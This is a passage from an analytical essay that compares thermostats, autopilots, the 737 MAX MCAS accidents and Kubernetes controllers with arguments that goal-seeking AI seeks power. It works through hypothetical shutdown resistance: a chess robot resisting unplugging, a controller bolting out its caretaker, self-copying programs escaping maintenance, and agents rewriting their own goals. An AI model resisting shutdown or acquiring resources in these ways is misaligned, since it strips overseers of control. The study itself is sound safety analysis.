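| Pushing on the controlled variable | Opens a window, which cools the room as much as a ten-degree drop in the weather | The heating rises to 25 degrees and the room returns to 20 |
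| Cutting the loop's power | Unplugs the controller and heater | The heating stops and the room cools to 5 |
| Changing the setpoint | Turns the dial down to 15 | The heating falls to 10 degrees and the room settles at 15 |
| Stopping a loop that another loop keeps running | Quits the control program, which a second program checks every minute | The second program restarts it within a minute |

The heater's loop counteracts only the open window. It can't counteract the loss of its own power, and if the setpoint is changed, it holds the new one as reliably as it held the old one. When the visitor quits the control program, the second program counteracts that.

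The controller can compensate for a weakened heater, but not for being unplugged. If the visitor halves the heater's strength, the room starts to cool, and the controller doubles its demand from 15 degrees to 30. As long as it is running, the controller responds to any interference that reaches it as an error the same way it responds to bad weather.

A new setpoint also may not last if a higher loop controls it. In the layered heating system, the upper loop had set the water target to 60 degrees. If the visitor turns it down to 40, the room cools to 12 degrees and the upper loop raises the water target again, to above 57 within an hour. To keep the water target down, the visitor would have to change the room target.

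### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The first officer was flying the approach by hand and, at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs. This in effect changed the setpoint, and the automatic system responded as it would have to a deliberate change. Thrust increased and the aircraft leveled off above its descent path. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode, but the crew never managed to. To leave it completely, they had to select both a new vertical mode and a new lateral one, which the operating manual didn't make clear.

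Thirteen seconds after the slip, someone engaged both autopilots. The Commission couldn't establish who did it, but thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. But the autopilots were still in go-around mode, so they began steering for a climb.

Two surfaces on the tail pitch an airliner's nose up or down. The elevators are hinged flaps that move with the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, which tilts as a whole. Pilots or autopilots adjust the stabilizer, which is called trimming, so that nobody has to keep pushing or pulling on the wheel. In this aircraft, a pilot who pushed hard enough could override the autopilot's control of the elevators, but the autopilot kept control of the stabilizer. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot trimmed it up. In about 18 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees in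 the nose-up direction, close to its limit. Judging from the cockpit recording, the first officer probably also used the electric trim switch three times, but that switch doesn't work while an autopilot is engaged.

The push on the wheel was a disturbance to the autopilot, like a gust of wind. The trimming worked much like integral action, because the stabilizer kept moving as long as the aircraft was off the path that go-around mode required.

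After about 30 seconds, the first officer switched off the autopilots, and nothing opposed this. But the stabilizer stayed where they had left it, and the first officer told the captain, "I still cannot push it down." When the heater in the cold room wound up, the excess demand was a number inside the controller, so unplugging the controller would have removed its effect. At Nagoya, the autopilots had moved the stabilizer itself, so switching them off did not undo their trimming.

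Another automatic function then increased thrust to prevent a stall, because the wings were meeting the air at more than 11.5 degrees. With the stabilizer so far out of position, the extra thrust pushed the nose up by a further 9.5 degrees, to 18. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, but the aircraft kept climbing. He then apparently decided to go around after all and added more thrust. The aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed, 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever.

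Crews and autopilots had worked against each other in similar ways in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993, Airbus recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the wheel above 400 feet. China Airlines planned to install it when its flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting so far out of trim.

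The modification made a hard push switch off the autopilot, which would otherwise have opposed the push as a disturbance. Below 400 feet, however, a modified autopilot would still have trimmed against the pilot. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) therefore recommended that an autopilot disconnect at any altitude and in any mode when a pilot overrides it.

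### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a new automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve the aircraft's handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were up. With a good sensor, it was an ordinary negative feedback loop. If the measured angle went above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down, and once the angle had fallen far enough, it moved the stabilizer back.

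On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, maintenance staff had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and the replacement read 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors on each flight.

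The flight's log shows 26 bursts of automatic nose-down trim in less than six and a half minutes after the crew retracted the flaps for the last time. The captain countered each of the first 21 with nose-up trim. Stabilizer positions range from 0, full nose-down, to about 17. While the captain was flying, the recorded positions stayed mostly between 4.5 and 6.3. The captain then handed the controls to the first officer. Over the next few bursts, the automatic trim ran for about 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for 8. The stabilizer went from 5.4 to 0.3 in less than 50 seconds. By then the first officer was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

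The loop couldn't remove its error because the error was in the sensor. At one point, the left sensor recorded 18 degrees and the right one −3. Suppose the threshold was 12 degrees (the real one varied with speed). To bring the left reading below 12, MCAS would have had to bring the true angle below −9, and at that angle the wings would push the aircraft toward the ground. A thermostat hanging over a lamp can remove a similar false error by letting the room get three degrees too cold. On flight 610, no stabilizer position could have removed the error in level flight.

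MCAS stopped after one complete movement until something reset it, so a persistent error alone wouldn't have produced so many bursts. Pressing one of the pilots' electric trim switches stopped MCAS but also reset it, and it trimmed down again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the reset. The designers assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If the pilots trimmed back less than that, each cycle left the nose lower than the one before.

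Boeing had disabled another way of stopping the movement. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column prevented the stabilizer from trimming the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for situations in which a pilot might well be pulling back, so engineers switched off this protection while MCAS was acting. MCAS could therefore resist this kind of interruption from the start, though it held no information about why the protection was switched off.

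The evening before flight 610, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. After several automatic nose-down movements, that captain set two switches to cut power to the trim motor, and the movements stopped. When the captain restored power a few minutes later, they resumed almost immediately. The captain cut the power again, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely, but didn't mention the switches in the maintenance report. The crew of flight 610 never recognized that the problem called for using the switches, and neither the flight manual nor pilot training covered MCAS.

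On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never read above 15.3. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. The sensor could then no longer measure the angle of the wings, so MCAS could not reliably lower the reading by moving the stabilizer.

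The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives this sequence. MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units, the crew trimmed it back up to 2.4, and MCAS moved it down to 0.4. The crew trimmed it up to 2.3 and set the cutout switches. Six seconds after the first officer called for the switches, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement, but the stabilizer didn't move.

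The switches also disabled the crew's electric trim, because it used the same motor as MCAS. The aircraft was still well out of trim, and for the next two and a half minutes the pilots had to pull on the columns as its speed increased. The French investigation bureau (BEA) summarizes the final report in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. According to that summary, the crew then used electric trim again, so the power must have been back on. About five seconds after their last input, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 to 1, and the aircraft dived.

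BEA agrees that MCAS contributed to the accident but argues that the crew did too, because they never reduced thrust and the excessive speed helped make the forces on the column and the hand-operated trim wheel unmanageable. Either way, people have a reason to switch a loop back on when the off switch also disables something they need. The designers of MCAS had connected it to a motor that the pilots already used, so MCAS did not create their dependence on that motor.

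### Deleting two of six copies

Engineers sometimes want a system to undo interruptions, and the autoscaler's software is built to do this. The *Controllers* page in the Kubernetes documentation compares Kubernetes' control loops to a thermostat.

Suppose an operator asks Kubernetes for six copies of a program and then deletes two. A controller counts four, compares this with six and requests two more. LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the replacement comes from this loop, not from the part of Kubernetes that assigns copies to machines. If the operator deletes two copies every minute for an hour, the controller will replace all 120. It would do the same if the copies had crashed, because the count is four in both cases.

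The operator can avoid all this by lowering the target. If the target is four, the same controller removes two of the six copies itself, and if the target is zero, it removes them all. But if an autoscaler sets the target, it will soon change four back to six, because the workload hasn't changed.

Stopping the controller may not interrupt the loop either. According to the Kubernetes documentation, operators can run the system so that another part takes over if a built-in controller fails. This backup is in place before any failure because its designers foresaw that controllers can fail.

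Such arrangements could become very hard to stop. For example, a hundred copies of a program might run on a hundred machines, each checking all the others every ten seconds and restarting any that have stopped. If someone shut down 99 of them, the remaining copy would restart the rest within ten seconds. To stop the program, someone would have to shut down all hundred copies within the same ten seconds. Each copy needs a list of the others and a restart command, but no information about what the program is for or why anyone would want to stop it.

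### Disturbance or resistance?

One might object that a system resists an interruption only if it responds to it as an interruption, rather than as one more disturbance to oppose. On this view, a heater that works harder when someone opens a window isn't resisting that person, and the autopilot at Nagoya would have trimmed the same way against a steady downdraft.

One objection is that the person at the controls meets the same force whether or not the system represents its subgoals. The first officer at Nagoya would have found the wheel no easier to push if the autopilot had contained a detailed model of pilots. The distinction could seem academic to someone deciding whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

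I think the objection is right about what the loop pursues and the reply is right about the danger, but the distinction has a practical use.

The test for the controlled variable helps predict which interruptions will work. An experimenter disturbs a quantity, such as temperature, and watches whether the system cancels the disturbance. The same test applies to whether the system is switched on, since a system that controls this will counteract being switched off. When the Lion Air and Ethiopian crews cut power to the trim motor, MCAS did nothing to restore it. MCAS therefore did not control whether it stayed on, and a crew that knew this could stop it with two switches.

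In Kubernetes, by contrast, the number of running copies of a program is a controlled variable, because a controller replaces copies that an operator deletes. The objection fails here because the loop does keep programs running.

### Acting before the interruption

None of these loops predicted a shutdown or acted beforehand to prevent one. The autopilots at Nagoya did nothing to stop the first officer from disconnecting them. MCAS sent its usual command to a motor that had no power. The Kubernetes controller doesn't make spare copies or move copies out of the operator's reach before a deletion, and afterward it restores the number of copies to exactly six.

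A loop's output depends on the signals it has received so far. Suppose a caretaker will switch off a heater at noon on one day but not on the next, and the weather is the same on both. Until noon, the heater receives the same signals on both days, so it must behave the same way. To act in advance on the first day only, it would need an earlier signal that differed between the days, such as the caretaker's footsteps, and something that connected that signal to a useful response.

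An engineer can set up a computer running on a backup battery to save its work, or start a copy of its program on another machine, when the charge falls to 5 percent. The computer needs no information about what happens when a battery runs out. If someone feeds it a false reading of 5 percent, it will do the same thing with a full battery.

Selection can also supply the connection without anyone planning it. Suppose that one of 1,000 programs happens to move to another machine whenever a maintenance notice appears. Each week a notice appears, and maintenance then stops half of the programs that stayed. An automatic process refills the 1,000 places by copying the survivors in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of programs that move to programs that stay begins at 1 to 999 and doubles every week. After ten weeks it is 1,024 to 999, so just over half of the programs now move before maintenance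 begins. An observer would see them escaping shutdown, although none of them represents shutdown or the benefit of avoiding it.

A single loop has more difficulty finding such a response by trial, because once it loses power it can't register the loss as an error or change its own connections. Some other part has to keep running, detect the damage and change how the loop responds to the next warning.

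A system with a suitable model could act before its first shutdown. If a heater's controller predicted that the power would fail at noon and the room would then cool, it could warm the room to 23 degrees beforehand. If it could also lock the switch cupboard, and its model included the caretaker, it might do that instead. But prediction alone wouldn't be enough. If the controller chose its actions only to reduce the error over the next ten minutes, neither action would help before 11:50, however accurately it predicted the afternoon.

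## 2008 to 2026: arguments that goal-seeking systems seek power

A controller that planned for the whole day and predicted the caretaker's visit at noon would have a reason to lock the switch cupboard. It would have the same reason if its target were 15 degrees instead of 20, or if its job were to play chess. Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable goal-seeking systems will tend to try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal.

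### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argues that, unless its designers are very careful, a robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The robot cannot play chess while it is off, so it gives a very low score to any action that would let it be turned off. More energy, matter and computing time would let it play more chess, or better chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that if the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, and its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

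In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) combined this with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are right, people can predict some of what a highly capable system will do without knowing its final goal.

The robot needs information to predict that pulling the plug will stop it, connect this with unplayed games, find an action that prevents it, and choose that action because of its predicted result. Omohundro says that it makes no difference whether engineers build a system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. But he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so he already assumes that it can work out which actions those are. When he discusses self-modification, he says explicitly that the system needs "at least some ability to model the future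 effects of its actions".

Omohundro also argues that systems will come to fit this description. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. Competitors exploit such inconsistencies, so a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove them, until it behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some consistent measure. But a system can be consistent without having foresight. The heater in the cold room consistently ranks temperatures by their distance from 20, yet it can't plan for the afternoon.

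Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, is more explicit about what information a system needs. To treat computing power as useful, a program needs the information that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more hardware. The entry also describes how a system could find computing power as a means by trial, without that information. Programmers might add computing power, the system might then do better, and training might reinforce whatever behavior had preceded the improvement.

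### Firewood from an indifferent forest

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the first formal version of the argument, assumes that the agent can find good plans. It divides the universe into regions. The agent spends resources in each region, and its actions may produce more resources. It scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. The agent is indifferent to a region whose state never affects the total.

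Suppose an agent has five logs and cares only about how many chess sets are in a cabin at the end. Each set takes one log. There is also a forest, to which the agent is indifferent. Felling it uses two logs for tools and yields ten. The agent can carve five sets if it leaves the forest alone and thirteen if it fells the forest first, so the best plan includes felling. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will leave people alone only if it cares about the state of the region where they live, and that even this may not protect them. It will trade with them only while trade brings in more than force would.

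The result changes if the agent's goal is to have exactly five chess sets. Felling the forest then leaves it neither better nor worse off, since it can ignore the extra logs. The paper's basic lemma also covers this case, because it establishes only that a plan does as well with a detour for resources as without one, provided the detour yields at least as many resources as it uses. The stronger conclusion, that the agent will take the detour, holds only if the agent has a use for the resources.

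The agent in this model "simply takes the best possible strategy" out of all feasible ones, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't describe how it finds that strategy. They say their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already thought Omohundro's argument obvious. The model is a useful check that the argument is consistent, but it can't show that any particular machine behaves like this agent.

### Counting targets

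Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open. Their environments have a finite number of fully observable states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as how well an optimal agent could do from that state, averaged over many reward functions.

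Suppose the heating controller can let the caretaker switch it off, or it can lock the cupboard and then hold the room permanently at either 20 or 15 degrees. If the reward for each of these three outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1, the controller's power is 1/2 when it is off, the average of one draw, and 2/3 when it is on with the cupboard locked, the average of the higher of two draws.

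The counting argument can be made by assigning the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the outcomes in every possible order, without random draws. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest reward, a minimizer picks the one with the lowest, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3.

| Reward for off / 20 degrees / 15 degrees | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 / 0 | Off | On | Even chance |
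| 10 / 0 / 5 | Off | On | Even chance |
| 5 / 10 / 0 | On | On | Even chance |
| 5 / 0 / 10 | On | On | Even chance |
| 0 / 10 / 5 | On | Off | On |
| 0 / 5 / 10 | On | Off | On |

The maximizer stays on in four of the six orderings, because two of the three outcomes require it to be on. If it could hold ten temperatures, staying on would be best in ten of every eleven orderings.

The other columns come from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which has the same table for an agent in the video game Pac-Man that can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency doesn't depend on optimal choice. Even the minimizer, which does as badly as it can, stays on in four cases. The satisficer has a weaker tendency, favoring staying on in two cases and neither option in the other four. The tendency depends on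 whether the decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that whenever the procedure chooses the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some of the rewards makes it choose the larger set. Their example of a procedure that isn't retargetable is a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice whatever the rewards.

The counts give every ordering the same weight, but people don't choose a heating system's targets at random, so four out of six is not the probability that a real controller would lock out a caretaker. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

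Their conclusion about shutdown also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. They prove it for agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next step compares immediate rewards, so the options beyond that step don't affect its choice.

Even a farsighted agent doesn't always head for the state that gives it the most power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a correction to an earlier account of the theorems, describes a student who can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third career and allows college afterward. The trade school leaves more options open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two students in three should go straight to college, because attending trade school first would delay them.

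### Helpful and pursued

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal with the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. People have several goals at once and rarely sacrifice all the others to one. A catastrophe would also require agents to pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no theorem that establishes this.

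The gap between what would help a system and what it pursues is even wider for simple feedback loops, but for a different reason. The reserve boiler in the cellar would help the saturated heater. The heater doesn't start the boiler because nothing connects its error signal to the boiler, not because of any scruples.

Thorstad also objects that we can infer almost nothing about designers from the theorems. If most reward functions would make a machine resist shutdown, designers need to exercise some judgment, but they would do that anyway. This is a fair criticism of using the counts as a forecast. It is weaker against the more modest claim that designers who don't think about shutdown shouldn't expect to get a compliant machine by luck.

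Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the numerical scores it gives to final outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws these scores at random without favoring any outcome. Power is then a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions, so the thesis contains "at least an element of truth". But the thesis often makes no prediction, because many pairs of options can't be ranked by power.

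Suppose an agent can take one of two keys, one to a cellar with a boiler and firewood and the other to a shed with paint and tools. Which key gives the agent more power depends on its goal, so an observer has to know the goal to predict the choice. A master key that opens both would be at least as useful as either key, whatever the goal. This is why Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power than of agents choosing between ordinary advantages.

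In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from randomly selected desires and finds that rational choice favors leaving less to chance and preserving the desires one already has. Thorstad notes that Gallow's short list of favored aims includes keeping options open but not seeking power as such.

All of this work assumes an agent that chooses among outcomes. Tarsney calls it a substantive assumption that agents maximize expected utility, and is skeptical of arguments like Omohundro's that any sufficiently optimized agent must do so.

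### The stubborn heater and its tuner

An ordinary heating loop doesn't choose among outcomes in this way. In a world with only a room, a heater and the weather, its rule might happen to be an optimal policy for staying near 20 degrees, but that world has no cupboard to lock. In a world with a cupboard and a caretaker, the loop is no longer optimal, so the theorems about optimal policies don't apply to it.

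Turning the dial from 20 to 15 changes the room's final temperature, but no dial setting makes the loop lock the cupboard. The loop is therefore not at all retargetable with respect to staying on or being switched off.

Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player collects items in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning program, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms can't make it leave. A better program that can explore the next three rooms will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and will leave to get a sword if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more impressive learning methods will generally be more retargetable, since much of a method's usefulness comes from people being able to apply it to different tasks.

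In this argument, the process that trains a system is retargetable, and the resulting system seeks power. The distinction matters a lot for feedback loops because engineers often tune them with an automatic process.

Suppose an engineer wires up 1,000 controllers at random, tests each one for 30 days and installs the one that kept the room at 20 degrees for the most hours. The caretaker enters the cupboard every day and switches the heating off for two hours, during which the room is too cold. The best ordinary controllers score 22 × 30 = 660 hours. One controller has a wire that bolts the cupboard door whenever the corridor light comes on. This keeps the caretaker out, so the controller scores 720 hours and the engineer installs it.

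The installed controller has a single fixed response and no information about caretakers. If someone leaves the corridor light on all night, it bolts the door even though nobody is there. The tuning program has no information about caretakers either, because it only compares totals. Yet the door is bolted because this helps to keep the room warm, and if the engineer had set the program to minimize fuel use, it would have installed a controller that left the heating off. The tuning program is retargetable, although each controller it installs has a fixed response. Tuning to a metric has therefore produced a means of resisting interruption that no part of the system represents as a means.

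Like Ashby's ultrastable search, the tuner can find only what its settings include, so some of the random wiring had to reach the bolt. The caretaker also had to come during the tests, and the metric had to register the lost hours. Otherwise, the controller with the bolt would have had no advantage over a good ordinary one.

Thorstad's point about designers also applies here. He warns against treating a threat as serious when it has a simple technical fix, and anyone who noticed the bolt could disconnect it in a minute. But nobody could tell from a score of 720 hours how the controller achieved it. Many ordinary measures of performance, such as hours of service or tasks completed, also reward staying on, so the problem doesn't depend on the engineer choosing an unusual metric.

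### When enough heat is enough

A target of 20 degrees seems much safer than a target of "as warm as possible". If one heater can hold the room at 20, a second won't bring it any closer to the target tonight, and too much heat counts as an error just as too little does. A system that maximizes warmth would always benefit from another heater.

Arbital's entry tests this intuition with a superintelligence whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Pressing the button takes very few resources, but the system would build fortresses around it and store energy to maintain the fortresses and repair the button. Although the goal is tightly bounded, the system could always do more to make sure the button stays pressed.

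A planner will add a backup heater whenever the gain in reliability exceeds any penalty for adding it. Suppose each heater has one chance in ten of breaking down during a winter, independently of the others, and one working heater is enough. With one heater, the room stays at 20 all winter with a probability of 0.9. With two, the probability is 0.99, with three it is 0.999, and with four it is 0.9999. A planner that maximizes this probability will always add another heater, because the gain never falls to zero. If the planner instead maximizes this probability minus 0.001 for each heater, it stops at three, because a fourth would raise the probability by only 0.0009.

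Now suppose the planner has to keep the room at 20 through 50 winters, with every heater replaced each summer, and each additional heater still costs 0.001 over the whole period. Three heaters succeed with a probability of about 0.951 and four with about 0.995, so the fourth is now worth adding. The planner stops at five. The longer period makes a larger reserve worthwhile, even though the target temperature is the same.

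The heater with integral action doesn't make this calculation. It doesn't accumulate resources because its target is bounded and it responds only to errors that have already occurred. A system with the same target and the ability to predict lacks the second safeguard, since it can respond to errors before they occur.

Bounding an agent's utilities doesn't do much by itself to prevent power-seeking. In Tarsney's model, every agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and power is still a convergent goal. Having the agent accept any plan above a threshold helps only partly. A planner that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of a warm winter could stop at two heaters. But a plan with fifty is also acceptable, and a satisficer of the kind Turner and Tadepalli describe picks among the acceptable plans at random. To rule out the fifty heaters, the designer has to make them count against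 a plan.

Heaters are also the harmless part of the reserve. If the caretaker is the most likely cause of a cold room, adding a sixth heater on the same switch doesn't help, but bolting the cupboard does.

### A language model in the loop

Engineers now build feedback loops around language models. In the "language agents" that Tarsney describes, a user states an objective, a language model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and updates it in response to what happens. In 2016, Arbital's entry described machine learning as well short of the abilities that instrumental convergence requires. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes language agents that act over thousands of reasoning steps.

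Suppose a program reads the thermometer every ten minutes. It sends the reading to a language model along with the target of 20 degrees and a list of commands, and carries out the command that the model returns. This is a plain negative feedback loop with a fixed setpoint. If someone closes the radiator valve, the layered heating system described earlier keeps raising the target water temperature. The language model, whose training text covered boilers, valves, plumbers and electric heaters, may instead infer that hot water isn't reaching the radiators. If the commands include sending email, it may use email to call a plumber or to order an electric heater.

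The programmer built none of these means into the loop, so this loop is a counterexample to the claim that feedback loops only use means fixed in advance. But the component that chooses the command contains the information that plumbers open valves and that open valves warm rooms, so the loop is not an example of a subgoal without representation. The passport office is similar, because its clerks understood what a larger budget was for.

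A component may contain information that doesn't control what it does, as with the overtrained mice. To apply the link-cutting test here, an experimenter could tell the model that a plumber has rerouted the boiler's pipe to the garden, and see whether the model stops sending commands to fire the boiler before the room has had time to get colder. If the commands continue, the model may be repeating a pattern from its earlier replies, even if it would correctly explain, when asked, why the boiler no longer helps.

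A message that the caretaker will switch off the controller at noon would also give the loop an early warning together with information that connects it to the goal, a combination that the autopilots and MCAS lacked. The ten-minute cycle doesn't prevent a reply from being based on events expected much later. But Thorstad cites evidence that existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so a model with the information that bolting the door would keep the heating on may also have the information that bolting it would be wrong. Only experiments can show which command the model will return.

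In 2025, Roland Pihlakas and co-authors tested language models on tasks that required them to hold a quantity steady, and some drifted into maximizing it. The heater can't fail this way, because it has the subtraction 20 − x built in, and the result turns negative as soon as the room is too warm. A language model has to reapply the target at every step, using instructions that are further back in its input as the record of its own actions grows.

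This kind of drift matters for the argument about bounded targets because a system that has begun to maximize warmth can use every additional heater. But pushing a quantity past its target is different from acquiring the means to push it further, so a model's failure to regulate is by itself weak evidence that it would seek resources.

Wang and colleagues propose using cybernetics to prevent such failures. They treat the language model as the regulator, the text in its context window as the state of the system, and the results of its actions as the feedback. They adapt six principles from Wiener, Ashby and others into rules for designing agents. One rule addresses models that repeat an earlier plan without taking in the latest result, like a feedback loop with a broken sensor. They propose software that makes the model acknowledge each result before it plans the next action.

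They recommend two loops to counter goal drift. A fast loop repeats the original task to the model at intervals, keeps an explicit list of goals and subgoals, and replans when the agent begins to stray. A slow loop revises the goal if the agent keeps failing to stay within bounds. The fast loop makes sense if models drift because later text buries their instructions. It would help less with a model that interprets the instruction correctly but tries to raise any number it controls.

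Wang and colleagues base the slow loop on Ashby's ultrastability, but unlike Ashby's homeostat, whose limits were fixed, the slow loop can change its own limits. Like Morecroft's firm with its drifting delivery target, an agent that rewrites a goal it keeps missing could eliminate its error by giving up on the task or by adopting a goal its users never chose. Wang and colleagues do allow the slow loop to ask a human overseer for clarification instead of rewriting the goal.

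Another of their rules, an application of Ashby's law of requisite variety, is that an agent in a complicated environment needs more tools and better ways to combine them. This is good advice for getting work done, but it also increases the number of outcomes the agent can reach while it is running. In Turner and Tadepalli's counts, that number determines how many targets are better served by staying on.
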